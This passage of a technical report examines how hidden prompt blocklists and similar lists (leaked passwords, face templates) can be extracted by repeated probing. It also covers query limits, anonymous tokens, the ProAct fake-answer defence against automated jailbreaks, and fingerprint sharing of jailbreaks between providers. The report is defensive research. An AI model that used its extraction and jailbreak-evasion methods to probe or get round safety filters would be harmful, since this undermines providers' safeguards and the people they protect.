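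Blass and Noubir make no assumption about how the entries are spread. Their protocol compares bit strings by Hamming distance and tests every pair, so computing time grows with the product of the two set sizes. Comparing 128 items with about 131,000 took 90 minutes. At that rate, checking one request against 13,811 entries would take about four seconds.

Those strings had only 16 digits, and the test counted two strings as close if they differed in fewer than eight. Two random strings would pass about 40% of the time, so the experiment measures the protocol's speed but not whether its matches are useful. Turning each number of an embedding into one digit would give strings of 1,024 digits, with an allowed difference of perhaps 200. The work grows with both the string length and the allowed difference, so one request would take about two hours on the same hardware, although many processors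 could share the work.

### One query against a long list

Most of these tests compare two large sets, but a chatbot has to check one request at a time. The closest precedent is the face search in *Fuzzy Labeled Private Set Intersection with Applications to Private Real-Time Biometric Search* (Uzun, Chung and colleagues, 2021), which compares one photograph with a hidden database of faces. The searcher receives only the label attached to a match, such as a name, and the database's owner learns nothing. For a blocklist, the label could be "blocked".

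One face-search system turns each face into a string of binary digits, compares samples of those digits, and passes the results to a protocol for exact matches. Searching 10,000 faces over a long-distance connection took 146 milliseconds and sent 12.1 MB. Searching a million faces took 1.66 seconds and sent 40.8 MB, after 37.5 seconds of preparation. The system missed 0.75% of true matches while allowing up to ten false matches across the million faces.

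That speed would be good enough for a chatbot, but the accuracy might not be. A person searching for a face can look through ten wrong candidates, but a blocklist blocks a request as soon as one entry matches. Blass and Noubir also point out that the method guarantees nothing for pairs that are neither clearly close nor clearly far apart. Photographs of different people may seldom fall in that middle range, but prompts often do, like the theatre's question about the history of magic.

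## What repeated queries reveal about a hidden list

A prober learns a little about the list from each answer, and after hundreds of queries he may know enough to work out an entry. Pal and colleagues measured this cumulative leakage for passwords, and biometrics researchers have studied the same problem for faces.

### Why "similar" tells a prober more than "no match"

Suppose a host picks a whole number from 1 to 100 and a player tries to guess it. If the host says only whether a guess is right, each wrong guess rules out one number. Now suppose the host also says "close" when a wrong guess is within 5 of the number. If the player guesses 40 and hears "no", he can rule out the 11 numbers from 35 to 45. If he hears "close", only 10 numbers are left.

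If a service checks only for exact matches, someone who guesses "Maple8" when Nadia's leaked password is "Maple7" learns only that one guess was wrong. MIGP also reports when a guess is close to a leaked password. If the prober tries "maple7" and gets "similar", he can rule out every password that doesn't have "maple7" among its variants, which is nearly all of them.

When Cloudflare released its version of MIGP, it warned that checking for similar passwords can make extraction more effective, since each query can cover more leaked passwords.

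### A guessing game for one password

To study extraction, Pal and colleagues defined a game. A computer picks a target password at random, with each password as likely to be picked as it is to be used by people. The attacker knows the username, how common each password is, and how the service makes its variants. He can send a fixed number of queries, each of which returns "match", "similar" or "none", and then has to name the target. The game assumes a perfect protocol, so anything he learns comes from the answers alone.

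Finding the best series of queries is NP-hard, which means that no known method can do it quickly when there are many candidate passwords. Pal and colleagues proved this by showing that a fast method would also solve an older problem already known to be NP-hard, how to identify one item out of many with as few yes-or-no questions as possible on average. Earlier researchers had proved a similar result for websites that let people log in despite a small typo. Their proof didn't apply to MIGP, because those websites only accept or reject a password, while MIGP also distinguishes a near match from an exact one.

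The proof doesn't protect the list much, because an attacker can do well without using the best strategy. Pal and colleagues used an approximate strategy that is fast enough to use in practice. In theory it could need many more guesses than the best strategy, by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates, but in the simulation it recovered a lot of passwords.

### The simulation on 25,000 accounts

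The researchers split a large collection of leaked passwords into two halves with no users in common, giving one half to a simulated service and the other to an attacker. They picked 25,000 username and password pairs from the service's half and had the attacker try to recover each password given its username. The attacker could learn from his own half which passwords were popular, but nothing about these particular users.

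| What the service checks for | 10 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matches only | 1.64% | 3.36% | 6.57% |
| 10 variants per password | 2.14% | 5.22% | 13.58% |
| 100 variants per password | 1.69% | 3.54% | 17.18% |

With 1,000 queries per account, checking for 10 variants roughly doubled the share of passwords the attacker recovered. Checking for 100 variants raised the share from 6.57% under exact checking to 17.18%. The paper describes this as a 2.8-fold increase, but it is about 2.6-fold.

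To keep the computation manageable, the attacker considered only the million most common passwords. About 24% of people use one of these, so even a perfect attack could not have recovered much more than 24% of users' passwords. With 100 variants and 1,000 queries, the attacker found about 70% of the passwords that could have been found.

A real attacker might do better than the simulated one, who had no data about his targets. Many people appear in several breaches, and someone who already had one of Nadia's old passwords could start from that instead of a list of popular ones.

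### Why more variants can help less

With 10 or 100 queries, the attacker recovered fewer passwords from the service with 100 variants than from the one with 10. Having more variants made the attack harder below about 230 queries.

The number game shows why. Suppose the host says "close" for any guess within 25 of the number. A player who guesses 50 has about an even chance of hearing "close", but about 50 numbers then remain, and he will probably run out of guesses before he finds the right one. If "close" means within 5, he hears it less often, but only about ten numbers remain when he does. Similarly, a service with 100 variants per password returns "similar" more often, but each "similar" leaves more candidates, and an attacker needs many queries to sort through them.

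Part of the effect comes from the attacker's strategy. With perfect play, he would never do worse against MIGP than against an exact-match service, because he could ignore the "similar" answers. But in a further test on people who didn't use common passwords, he sometimes did worse against MIGP when he had 100 queries or fewer. Pal and colleagues suspect that the strategy they used works poorly when queries are scarce. The recovery rates are therefore best read as minimums, especially in the columns for 10 and 100 queries.

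### Removing the most common passwords

Pal and colleagues' main remedy is to delete the most popular passwords and their variants from the hidden list. The attacker's best guesses then always return "none", so he learns nothing from them and has to query passwords that few people use.

Suppose an attacker targets 1,000 accounts on the list and sends 1,000 queries about each. The table shows how many passwords he would recover on average, based on the simulation's percentages.

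| Who makes the variants | Nothing removed | 10,000 most common passwords removed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (exact matches only) | 66 | 3 |
| Service makes 10 | 136 | 33 |
| Service makes 100 | 172 | 49 |
| Service and user make 10 each | Not reported | 85 |
| User makes 100 | Not reported | 106 |

For the service with 100 variants, removal cuts the number of recovered passwords from 172 to 49, or from 17.18% to 4.87%. Pal and colleagues emphasise that this is lower than the 66 recovered from an exact-match service with nothing removed. But if the exact-match service removed the same passwords, the attacker would recover only 3. When both services remove them, the one with 100 variants reveals about 18 times as many passwords.

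Removing far fewer passwords also helps, because a few are so popular. Removing the top 100 cuts the number of passwords the attacker recovers from 172 to 109. Removing the top 1,000 cuts it to 92, which is still more than an exact-match service reveals with nothing removed.

Some of the 49 are probably lucky guesses, because the attacker has to name a password at the end even if he has learned nothing, and he can always name a popular one. With only ten queries, he still got 0.70% of passwords right after the removal, but almost none among people who didn't use a removed password. With 1,000 queries, he recovered 2.56% of those people's passwords from the service with 100 variants, 2.98% from the one with 10, and 0.27% from an exact-match service. So people who choose less common passwords are at little risk overall, but checking for variants increases that risk about tenfold.

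A password service loses little by removing common passwords from its list. Removal reduces the storage needed for 100 variants by 18%, and the user's software can warn about those passwords without querying the service.

A prompt filter would lose much more protection if it stopped checking for the most common harmful prompts, because those prompts would then reach the model. The provider would have to rely on its other safeguards, such as the model's own refusals, to stop them.

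### The cost of letting users make variants

The last two rows of the table cover cases where the user's software makes some or all of the variants. Even with the common passwords removed, the attacker recovers 106 passwords per 1,000 accounts (10.60%) if users can send 100 variants at a time, more than twice the 49 he recovers when the service makes all 100.

Because the service can't check that the blinded values are variants, an attacker can use 1,000 queries to make up to 100,000 unrelated guesses. In the simulation, against a list with ten variants per password, ten queries with ten guesses each recovered 1.02% of passwords, the same share as 100 queries with one guess each.

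In theory, the service could require a zero-knowledge proof, which would show that the hidden values are variants of one password without revealing it. Pal and colleagues leave open whether such proofs can be made practical here.

Ten variants from each side gave the best protection against credential tweaking in the earlier simulation, but they also let an extractor recover 85 passwords per 1,000 accounts. Pal and colleagues therefore advise against user-made variants for sensitive data.

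### Leaks in MIGP itself

MIGP reveals more than its answers, although all these figures assume it doesn't. In *Breach Extraction Attacks*, presented at a leading security conference in May 2024, Dario Pasquini and three colleagues described precisely what the protocol leaks and assessed how much this helps someone extract passwords. They also found that Cloudflare's implementation leaks information that the original design doesn't.

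Their attacker is honest but curious, so a service couldn't catch him by looking for malformed messages.

They propose a redesign, MIGP 2.0, to minimise the leakage and prevent the attacks they found. A better protocol can bring a real service closer to the perfect one in Pal and colleagues' game, but the attacker in that game still recovered up to 17.18% of passwords. MIGP 2.0 therefore can't prevent that kind of extraction unless it also changes what an attacker can learn from the answers.

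The original designers had noticed some ways that a bucket can reveal more than it should. Anyone who downloads a bucket can see how many codes it contains. If two of a person's leaked passwords share a variant, the prototype stores it only once, so the bucket's size depends slightly on how similar the passwords are. Pal and colleagues weren't sure whether an attacker could use this, given how many people share each bucket. Cloudflare suggests adding dummy entries to hide the true number, and in 2021 listed this as a future improvement.

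Unlike Pal and colleagues' design, Cloudflare's public demonstration stores, for each leaked password, an extra entry that matches the username alone, so anyone can find out whether a person appears in the breach data. This may be useful to that person, but it also lets an extractor avoid wasting queries on people who aren't on the list.

### What any similarity check gives away

Besides passwords, services also compare biometric data by similarity. A face recognition system stores an embedding of each person's face and accepts a new photograph if its embedding is close enough. Fingerprint and iris systems make similar comparisons. The stored data is sensitive because people can't replace their faces the way they can replace a password, so researchers have studied how much a system's answers reveal about it.

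Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues (2023), in *Exploit the Leak*, calculated how many queries an attacker might need to recover a hidden string of binary digits. The system accepts any string that differs from the hidden one in at most ε of its n digits. If it returns only yes or no, the worst case is on the order of

2^(n − ε) + n + 2ε queries

The first term is the number of queries needed to find any string that the system accepts. The other two terms are the queries needed to get from that string to the hidden one. For a string of 256 digits and a threshold of 32, the first term is a 68-digit number. A cleverer search needs fewer queries, but still too many to be feasible. Once the attacker has one accepted string, though, recovering the whole hidden string takes only about 256 + 64 = 320 more queries.

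If the system also reveals how many digits differ, the attacker can skip the long search and needs at most about two queries per digit, or 512 in this example. If it reveals which digits differ, one or two queries are enough. Responding only when there is a match doesn't make the system any safer because, as Durbet and colleagues point out, the attacker can interpret the lack of a response as a non-match.

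The only real obstacle, then, is finding the first near match. The calculation assumes that the attacker starts with no idea where to look, but with faces he can try photographs of other people. If a system wrongly accepts 1% of strangers, he will need about 100 faces on average to find one that it accepts as the target, or about 1,000 if it wrongly accepts 0.1%.

In *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) tested what an attacker can do after that. They chose 300 people from each of two public photo collections and turned their faces into embeddings of 512 numbers with two widely used models. The attacker could submit any embedding and learned only whether the system accepted it.

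Depending on the model, the photos and the threshold, he recovered between 97.6% and 100% of the hidden embeddings almost exactly, with an error of less than 1% of the system's threshold. The way the system encrypted the embeddings made no difference, because the attack used only the system's answers. The accepted embeddings form a cone centred on the hidden one, so the cone's position determines the hidden embedding.

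| What the attacker has | Queries per face |
|---|---|
| Yes-or-no answers | More than 10,000 |
| Yes-or-no answers and an AI model of what faces look like | About 2,000 |
| Similarity scores, and a free choice of what to submit | About 50 |

Each yes-or-no answer reveals much less than a score, but enough of them reveal just as much. The AI model reduces the number of queries needed because real faces take up only a small part of the space of possible embeddings. Knowing which passwords are popular helps a password extractor in much the same way.

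Rahimi and colleagues also tried a much simpler attack that submitted only real faces of other people and averaged the ones the system wrongly accepted. With the same number of queries, it came as close to the hidden embedding as the earlier attack for at most 4% of targets, and for none in most of the tests. So a large collection of near matches doesn't by itself reveal the entry they are near.

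### Nobody seems to have measured this for prompts

No one seems to have published a measurement of how much of a prompt blocklist a user could recover by probing it. The results for passwords and faces can't substitute for one, because prompt filters differ from both in important ways.

Some of the differences favour the provider. A chatbot user submits text, which the provider's software turns into an embedding, so he can't choose the embedding freely as the face attacker could. In this respect he is more like the attacker who had only real faces and mostly failed. The provider can also keep its embedding model secret, whereas the face attacker had a copy. A refusal doesn't show which entry triggered it or, unlike MIGP's answers, whether the match was exact or near.

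Private matching would remove some of this protection. In many protocols that compare embeddings privately, the user's software computes the embedding and sends it in hidden form. The service has no way to check whether the embedding came from a real prompt, so the results for faces would apply more directly to these protocols.

Other differences favour the prober. He may not need a long search for his first near match, because collections of jailbreaks are public and a provider may well have put some of them on its list. He may also need only the general meaning of an entry, which a near match already gives him, whereas someone trying to get into Nadia's account needs her exact password or one close enough to guess the rest.

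Replacing the list with a trained model might not keep the entries secret. *On the Account Security Risks Posed by Password Strength Meters* (2025) examined 11 programs that rate password strength and found that five of them, all trained on real passwords, let an attacker infer which passwords were in their training data.

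## Limiting how many questions a user can ask and what the answers tell

Pal and colleagues' simulated attacker recovered about 2% of passwords with ten queries per account and up to 17% with 1,000, so an obvious defence is to limit the number of queries. Pal and colleagues warn that such limits slow extraction but don't prevent it, and the limits also inconvenience some honest users. A provider can also make each answer less informative.

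### Counting queries per user

A service that counts queries has to decide which ones to count together. For MIGP, Pal and colleagues advise against relying on the bucket number alone. A guess about Nadia's password should arrive with the number of her bucket, but the service can't check whether the blinded password belongs to that bucket. Pal and colleagues suggest counting by cookie, by IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) or by anonymous token.

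Cloudflare's MIGP service limited queries by IP address. Many other services give each customer a key after a slow or paid registration. Pal and colleagues say such keys wouldn't work for Cloudflare's firewall, presumably because the firewall checks the password of anyone who tries to log in to a customer's website.

An IP address is a poor way to identify a person, because many people can share one, as VPN users do. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) describes a service that allows each client ten requests a second and so allows a shared address 100. If 50 people are using that address, each gets only two a second. VPN users are also more likely to be blocked outright, according to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025). When a website blocks an attack from an AI agent platform, it may also block everyone else who uses the platform.

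Most chatbots have user accounts, which are a better basis for a limit if they are hard to get. Mozilla's *PACT anonymous credentials for the web* (2026) explains that a limit has to be tied to something scarce, such as a phone number, a paid subscription or a piece of hardware. Otherwise an attacker can create as many identities as they need.

### Campaigns with thousands of accounts

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* reported that three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had held over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The companies wanted to copy Claude's abilities by distillation (training one model on the answers of a stronger one), not to find a blocklist.

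Accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, which a busy honest customer could easily reach. A limit of 1,000 queries per account would not have affected the traffic if it had been spread evenly, but Moonshot made 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of accounts, or thousands per account. A lower limit might have slowed Moonshot, but accounts were easy to replace. Anthropic found that one network of resellers ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and replaced each one that was banned.

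OpenAI has had similar trouble. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* (September 2026) describes an attempt to extract its models' normally hidden reasoning. In November, OpenAI set out its defences in *Combatting adversarial distillation*. They combine model training, safeguards, detection and enforcement. According to 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026), a Chinese news report on that post, OpenAI bans thousands of coordinated accounts a week, sometimes tens of thousands, and removes whole networks at once.

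Providers therefore look for patterns across accounts in addition to counting queries. Anthropic noticed accounts that shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Tens of thousands of variations on a request for careful data analysis look suspicious when they come from hundreds of accounts, even though a single such request looks innocent.

In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance. An honest company that signs up to run one large job would fit that description. Anthropic found that fraudsters most often exploited its programmes for students, security researchers and startups, so these groups also face stricter checks.

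None of these reports describes an attempt to recover a blocklist. Such an attempt would probably be harder to notice by volume, because the attacks on passwords and faces took at most tens of thousands of queries per target, not millions. But it would probably produce an unusual number of refusals, which a provider could count if it can read its own verdicts.

### Making every query slow

A service can make each query take more computation without knowing who is asking. MIGP's keyed code uses two hash functions, H1 and H2, and the designers can replace either with a deliberately slow one. With Argon2, a hash function designed to be slow, Pal and colleagues needed about 95 milliseconds to compute one code.

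A check against 100 variants made by the service would take 596 milliseconds instead of 501, a delay Nadia would hardly notice. But if her browser made the variants, it would have to run the slow hash on each one, and the check would take over ten seconds.

The service has far more hashing to do, because it has to process every leaked password and every variant before it can answer any queries. Pal and colleagues estimate that this would take 361.5 CPU-years for their 1.14 billion leaked pairs, or more than four months on 1,000 processors. Without variants, it would take between three and four CPU-years, so almost all of the computation goes into catching near matches. Cloudflare left slow hashing out of its first deployment because it takes so much computation.

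A delay of 95 milliseconds isn't much of an obstacle to an attacker either. In the earlier example, he sent 1,000 queries about each of 1,000 accounts. The slow hashing would take one processor about 26 hours for all of those queries, but only a minute and a half for a single account's. Slow hashing therefore discourages someone who wants millions of passwords more than someone who wants only Nadia's. It also helps if thieves break into the service, because each guess at a stored password takes longer to test.

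An attacker can compute H1 before contacting the service, because it needs only a username and a password, but H2 also needs the service's reply. Making H2 the slow function therefore stops him from doing the slow work in advance. But a slow H1 lets the service change its secret key with less computation, because it can save H1's results and update them. Google's Password Checkup uses a slow H1 and a fast H2.

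### Puzzles that are slow for only one side

Pal and colleagues suggest avoiding centuries of preprocessing by giving the user's software a puzzle that takes time to solve but that the service can handle quickly. In a time-lock puzzle, for example, the software repeatedly squares a number, each time keeping only the remainder after dividing by a fixed number.

Suppose the starting number is 2, the divisor is 55 and the software has to square ten times. The remainders are 4, 16, 36, 31, 26, 16, 36, 31, 26 and 16, so the answer is 16. The service chose 55 by multiplying 5 by 11, and from these factors it can work out that the remainders of the powers of 2 repeat every 20 steps. Squaring ten times raises 2 to the power 1,024. Since 1,024 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 20, the service only has to calculate 2⁴, which is 16. Real puzzles use a divisor hundreds of digits long. Nobody knows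 a practical way to find the factors of such a number, so the user's software has to do every squaring.

Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so extra processors don't speed up a single puzzle, but they let a prober solve many puzzles at once. Honest users with old phones wait the longest.

A chatbot provider could also require users to solve puzzles, but slow hashing would not apply. The provider computes the embedding of each request itself, so the user performs no step of the check that could be slowed down. Developers who pay for each request already pay more the more queries they send.

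### Anonymous tokens

Tokens can limit how much someone uses a service without revealing who they are. The main standard is Privacy Pass, which Cloudflare has supported since 2019. Suppose each user may have 100 tokens an hour. For each token, the user's software picks a random number and blinds it, much as Nadia's browser blinded her password. An issuer that can recognise the user signs the blinded number, and the software removes the blinding. This leaves a valid signature on a number the issuer has never seen.

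The user sends one token with each request. The service checks the token's signature and confirms that nobody has used its number before. These checks show that the request is within somebody's limit, but the service can't find out whose, even with the issuer's help.

The issuer can't cancel tokens once it has signed them. If a service detects an attack, it can block the request, but the attacker can still use the remaining tokens. Cloudflare describes two newer designs that were under discussion at the IETF. One of them, the Anonymous Rate-Limited Credential (ARC), is a single credential that the user can present a fixed number of times.

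Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT) instead hold a balance that the service can't see. With each request, the user's software proves that the balance is high enough, and the service returns a new credential with an updated balance. The service can deduct more for a suspicious request, or end the user's access by not returning a new credential.

Cloudflare measured how much work each design requires. The figures for issuing cover 1,000 uses.

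| | Single-use tokens made with an OPRF | ARC | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server time to issue | 99 ms | 1.35 ms | 0.25 ms |
| Server time per use | 0.06 ms | 0.74 ms | 1.79 ms |
| Data the user sends per use | 96 bytes | 288 bytes | 1,867 bytes |
| Can the service cut someone off early? | No | No | Yes |
| Can the user send several requests at once? | Yes | Yes | No |

The newer credentials take less computation to issue but more to check, so single-use tokens still require less server computation overall. Even ACT takes less than two milliseconds per use, which is very little compared with running a large language model.

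Anonymity makes it harder to hold anyone responsible for abuse. Cloudflare describes a "rate limit trilemma", in which a system can have only two of three properties: decentralisation, anonymity and accountability. The open web is decentralised and anonymous, so a blocked user can return under a new account. If people log in through another company instead, websites can hold them to account, but that company learns which sites they visit. Combining anonymity with accountability probably requires a governing body that sets and enforces rules, and no widely deployed system offers users both.

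Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and others announced a design called PACT in June 2026. It would let a website that already knows someone, for instance as a paying subscriber, vouch for them to other sites. Those sites would learn that a source they trust had vouched for the visitor, but not which source.

Mozilla acknowledges that this secrecy has drawbacks. Sites would have to give all newcomers the same initial allowance, which in practice would be the amount justified by the least reliable source. They would also struggle to tell which source was vouching for abusers. The design still needs a thorough security analysis. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose another way to limit automated visitors without identifying them, but it is also only a draft.

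Some honest users could lose access if sites demanded proofs they can't provide. For example, Cloudflare says that issuing tokens only to devices whose manufacturer can vouch for them would exclude people with older devices. rud.is' *PACT the open web doesn't need another trust oligopoly* (2026) objects that PACT could concentrate trust in a few companies.

Anonymous tokens would also make probing harder to detect. If a provider can't tell which requests came from the same person, it can't look for a suspicious series of them, which is how Anthropic found the distillation campaigns. ACT only partly makes up for this, by letting suspicious requests use up the balance faster. A chatbot provider that already has its users' accounts and prompts would gain little from tokens. They would probably be more useful to a separate service that checked private requests against its own list.

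### What a refusal reveals

MIGP shows Nadia exactly what it found, but a chatbot can refuse a request without revealing which safeguard caused the refusal. No published study seems to measure how much hiding the safeguard protects a list, but a simple example suggests that it helps.

Suppose a blocklist catches 30 out of 100 harmful requests, and the model refuses 56 of the remaining 70. As long as all refusals look the same, the user sees 86 refusals and can't tell which 30 came from the list. The 14 answers are more informative, because they show that none of those requests was a near match for an entry on the list.

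This ambiguity does little to stop someone who only wants a harmful answer. After any refusal, he can try another wording without knowing which safeguard refused him. *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak* (Zhao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) argues that ordinary refusals help automated attacks because the software uses each one to improve its next prompt.

Providers can also leave detail out of their answers. OpenAI shows developers a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. According to 新智元, OpenAI trained copies of one model on either the full reasoning or the summaries and final answers. The copies trained on the full reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests. Withholding the full reasoning therefore makes a model harder to copy, but it also prevents honest developers from reading it.

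### Answers meant to mislead

ProAct, a defence that Zhao and colleagues first released in October 2025, replaces refusals with harmless text that looks like the output of a successful attack. The attacking software then counts the attempt as a success and stops.

If the theatre's chatbot used ProAct, a second model would first check whether the chatbot had refused a request. If it had, another model would write a fake answer from a short summary of the request. It might offer "the secret of the box trick" in Morse code that decodes to something meaningless. A separate evaluator would then judge whether the text looked like a real answer and send it back for revision if it didn't.

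Zhao and colleagues express the aim as maximising

S_j × (1 − S_g)

S_j is 1 if the attacker's software judges the answer harmful, and S_g is 1 if it really is. The product S_j(1 − S_g) is 1 only when the software mistakes a harmless answer for a harmful one.

The tests of ProAct covered six models, four automated attacks and four sets of harmful requests. The table shows the success rate on one of those sets, HarmBench, for X-Teaming, an attack that works over several messages. The last column gives the average fall in success rate across all the attacks and sets.

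| Model | X-Teaming without ProAct | X-Teaming with ProAct | Average fall, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 100% | 52% | 61 points |
| Llama-8B | 86% | 33% | 26 points |
| Qwen-32B | 99% | 64% | 54 points |
| GPT-OSS | 100% | 9% | 52 points |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 77% | 13% | 54 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 54% | 29% | 11 points |

The largest fall was from 94% to zero, for a simpler attack on Qwen-7B. The average fall for GPT-5-mini was small partly because most attacks on it rarely worked in the first place.

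ProAct also helped when GPT-4.1-mini already had a filter on its answers. With the filter alone, the X-Teaming attack succeeded between 8% and 26% of the time, depending on the set of requests, and adding ProAct cut this to between 0% and 2%. Another attack, DAGR, still succeeded between 30% and 41% of the time against both defences.

These results may overstate how well ProAct works, because GPT-4.1-mini judged the answers for the attackers and was also the standard model behind the defence. A different judge, or a person who read the answers carefully, might be harder to fool. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether fake answers protect a blocklist. Fake answers would presumably confuse a prober who couldn't tell them from real ones, but a prober who could would learn the same thing from a fake answer as from a refusal.

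The NSA, CISA and FBI similarly advise AI companies to counter distillation by subtly altering their answers to suspected copiers. They also report that the companies behind distillation campaigns detect such countermeasures using sophisticated systems for judging the quality of answers.

Zhao and colleagues report that ProAct doesn't make models less useful, because it acts only when the model has refused. They measured this with IFEval, a benchmark of ordinary instructions that a model has little reason to refuse, so their result gives little evidence about how ProAct affects people whose harmless questions the model refuses by mistake. Those people would get a fake answer and might believe it.

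ProAct can also act on signals from other filters, which could affect many more people. In the earlier example of a million requests, one filter blocked 5 harmful and 9,999 harmless ones. If ProAct gave fake answers to the requests that filter blocked, almost everyone who received one would be honest. Misleading users would be even harder to justify for a password service, because if it falsely told Nadia that her leaked password was safe, she would probably keep using it.

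## Sharing a blocklist with other services and opening it to outside checks

An attack that one company already blocks may still work on another company's model, so providers have good reason to tell each other about the attacks they find. But each additional copy of a blocklist is another copy that could leak. Hiding the list more carefully also makes it harder for outsiders to find out what the provider blocks.

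### Why competitors exchange jailbreaks

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit organisation in which leading AI developers work together on safety. In March 2025, its members agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models (including jailbreaks), attempts to break into or manipulate the models, and new capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. According to the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the agreement covers serious risks such as biological threats and advanced cyberattacks, and only members can take part. The Forum's director, Chris Meserole (2026), named six members in his June 2026 testimony: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

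The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged "jailbreak repositories". These are probably the closest thing to a shared prompt blocklist that companies have described publicly. The Forum doesn't give their size or say whether members use them to block requests, train classifiers or test their models. It plans to try sharing with companies outside the Forum, starting with other developers of advanced models.

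Competitors who exchange information must be careful about antitrust law, and the Frontier Model Forum says its arrangements ensure that they comply. In an issue brief, the Forum (2026) called for clearer frameworks and protections for companies that share information. It also suggested learning from cybersecurity, where companies have more experience sharing information about threats.

Sharing a blocklist has drawbacks even when it is legal. If several providers use the same list, someone who probes the least careful provider also learns about what the others block. Sharing also spreads mistaken entries to every provider that uses the list.

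Privacy rules can also stop a company from sharing a jailbreak from a customer's conversation, even with another of its own services. BinaryShield, the Microsoft researchers' fingerprint system, is meant to solve this problem.

### Turning a prompt into a fingerprint

When one service detects a suspicious prompt, BinaryShield processes it in four steps before anything leaves that service.

1. It replaces personal information with placeholders. In an example from Gill and colleagues, an instruction to transfer money from a named person's account keeps its structure but loses the name, the amount and the account number.
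2. It computes an embedding of the remaining text, with 768 numbers in the main tests.
3. The software keeps only the sign of each number, writing 1 if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For example, (0.31, −0.12, 0.05, −0.44) becomes 1010.
4. It flips some of these digits at random.

The service sends the result to the other services, which fingerprint the prompts in their own logs the same way. They compare fingerprints by Hamming distance, the number of digits that differ, and count a pair as a match if the distance is small enough. They report only how many matches they found.

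First removing personal information protects people whose prompts the service flagged by mistake. However, Gill and colleagues warn that the software that looks for names and numbers may miss some.

The random flips are an old idea called randomised response, which dates from a 1965 paper on survey methods. If people who answer an embarrassing question sometimes give the opposite answer at random, nobody can be sure what any one person really meant, but researchers can still estimate the overall result. In BinaryShield, the probability of keeping a digit is

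p = e^α / (e^α + 1)

where α is the privacy setting and e is about 2.718. A smaller α means more flips and more privacy. If α is 2, e^α is about 7.39, so p is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Each digit has a 12% chance of flipping, and about 92 of the 768 digits flip.

Each fingerprint has its own random flips, so two fingerprints of the same prompt differ wherever one flipped and the other didn't, in about 161 places when α is 2. Two completely random fingerprints differ in about 384. The threshold has to lie between these numbers. In a test where the researchers replaced ten words of each attack with synonyms, the best threshold was 276.

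### How well the fingerprints catch paraphrases

Gill and colleagues measured accuracy with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of reported matches that are real) with recall (the share of real matches that the system reports):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect system has an F1 of 1, and low precision or low recall reduces the score. The researchers compared BinaryShield with SimHash, an older kind of fingerprint that reflects a text's wording more than its meaning. On attacks that GPT-4o had paraphrased completely, SimHash had a precision of 0.75 and a recall of 0.80, for an F1 of 0.77. BinaryShield scored 0.94 with α set to 2. The gap was much smaller when the researchers replaced only 20 words per attack, with BinaryShield scoring 0.99 and SimHash 0.96.

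The table shows how BinaryShield's score on the paraphrases depends on the privacy setting.

| Privacy setting (α) | Digits flipped, out of 768 | F1 on paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 336 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 207 | 0.80 |
| 1.5 | 140 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 92 | 0.94 |
| 3 | 36 | 0.95 |

At the most private setting, BinaryShield's F1 of 0.65 was no better than the score from calling every pair a match. Half the pairs in the test were real matches, so that approach would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. BinaryShield produced 821 false positives at this setting.

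Even with a score of 0.94, BinaryShield has a fairly high false positive rate. Its precision was 0.92 and its recall 0.95. In a test with equal numbers of attack pairs and harmless pairs, this means it wrongly matched about 8% of the harmless pairs. At that rate, comparing one fingerprint with a log of 100,000 harmless prompts would produce about 8,000 false matches. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more paraphrases.

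The harmless pairs were also easy, because each consisted of two unrelated prompts. The test didn't include pairs where a harmless prompt resembles a harmful one, such as the theatre example's questions about the history of the trick and the magician's secret. BinaryShield would presumably make more mistakes on those. All the prompts were in English, so the test doesn't show whether the fingerprints still match after a prompt is translated.

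In a larger test, Gill and colleagues mixed paraphrased attacks into real chatbot conversations and ranked all the prompts by how close they were to a given attack. In a log of 100,000 prompts, the matching paraphrase ranked first 79.2% of the time, compared with 85.3% for ordinary embeddings, and in the top five 92.9% of the time, compared with 96.5%. This is more encouraging, because a security analyst could read five prompts and pick out the attack. But every search in this test had a match to find. In practice, many logs will contain none, and the analyst will still get five prompts to read.

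Fingerprints are also much faster to compare than embeddings. Searching the 100,000 prompts for 968 attacks took 0.38 seconds with fingerprints and 14.5 seconds with ordinary embeddings.

### What the random flips protect

Randomised response puts a precise limit on what someone can learn about each digit. When α is 2, a digit is about 7.4 times as likely to stay the same as to flip. Seeing a 1 therefore raises the odds that the original digit was a 1 by a factor of at most about 7.4, which leaves real doubt about any single digit.

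But a fingerprint has 768 digits, and the factors multiply. If two possible prompts have original fingerprints that differ in just ten places, the published digits can be up to 7.4^10, or nearly 500 million, times as likely under one prompt as under the other. In the usual accounting, the setting for the whole fingerprint is up to 768 × 2 = 1,536, which is so weak a guarantee that it rules out almost nothing.

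Someone who has a fingerprint made with α set to 2 can test whether it came from a particular prompt by computing that prompt's fingerprint without any flips and counting the places where the two differ. If the guess is right, they will differ in about 92 places, give or take 9 or so. If the fingerprints are unrelated, they will differ in about 384, give or take 14, so the two cases are hard to confuse.

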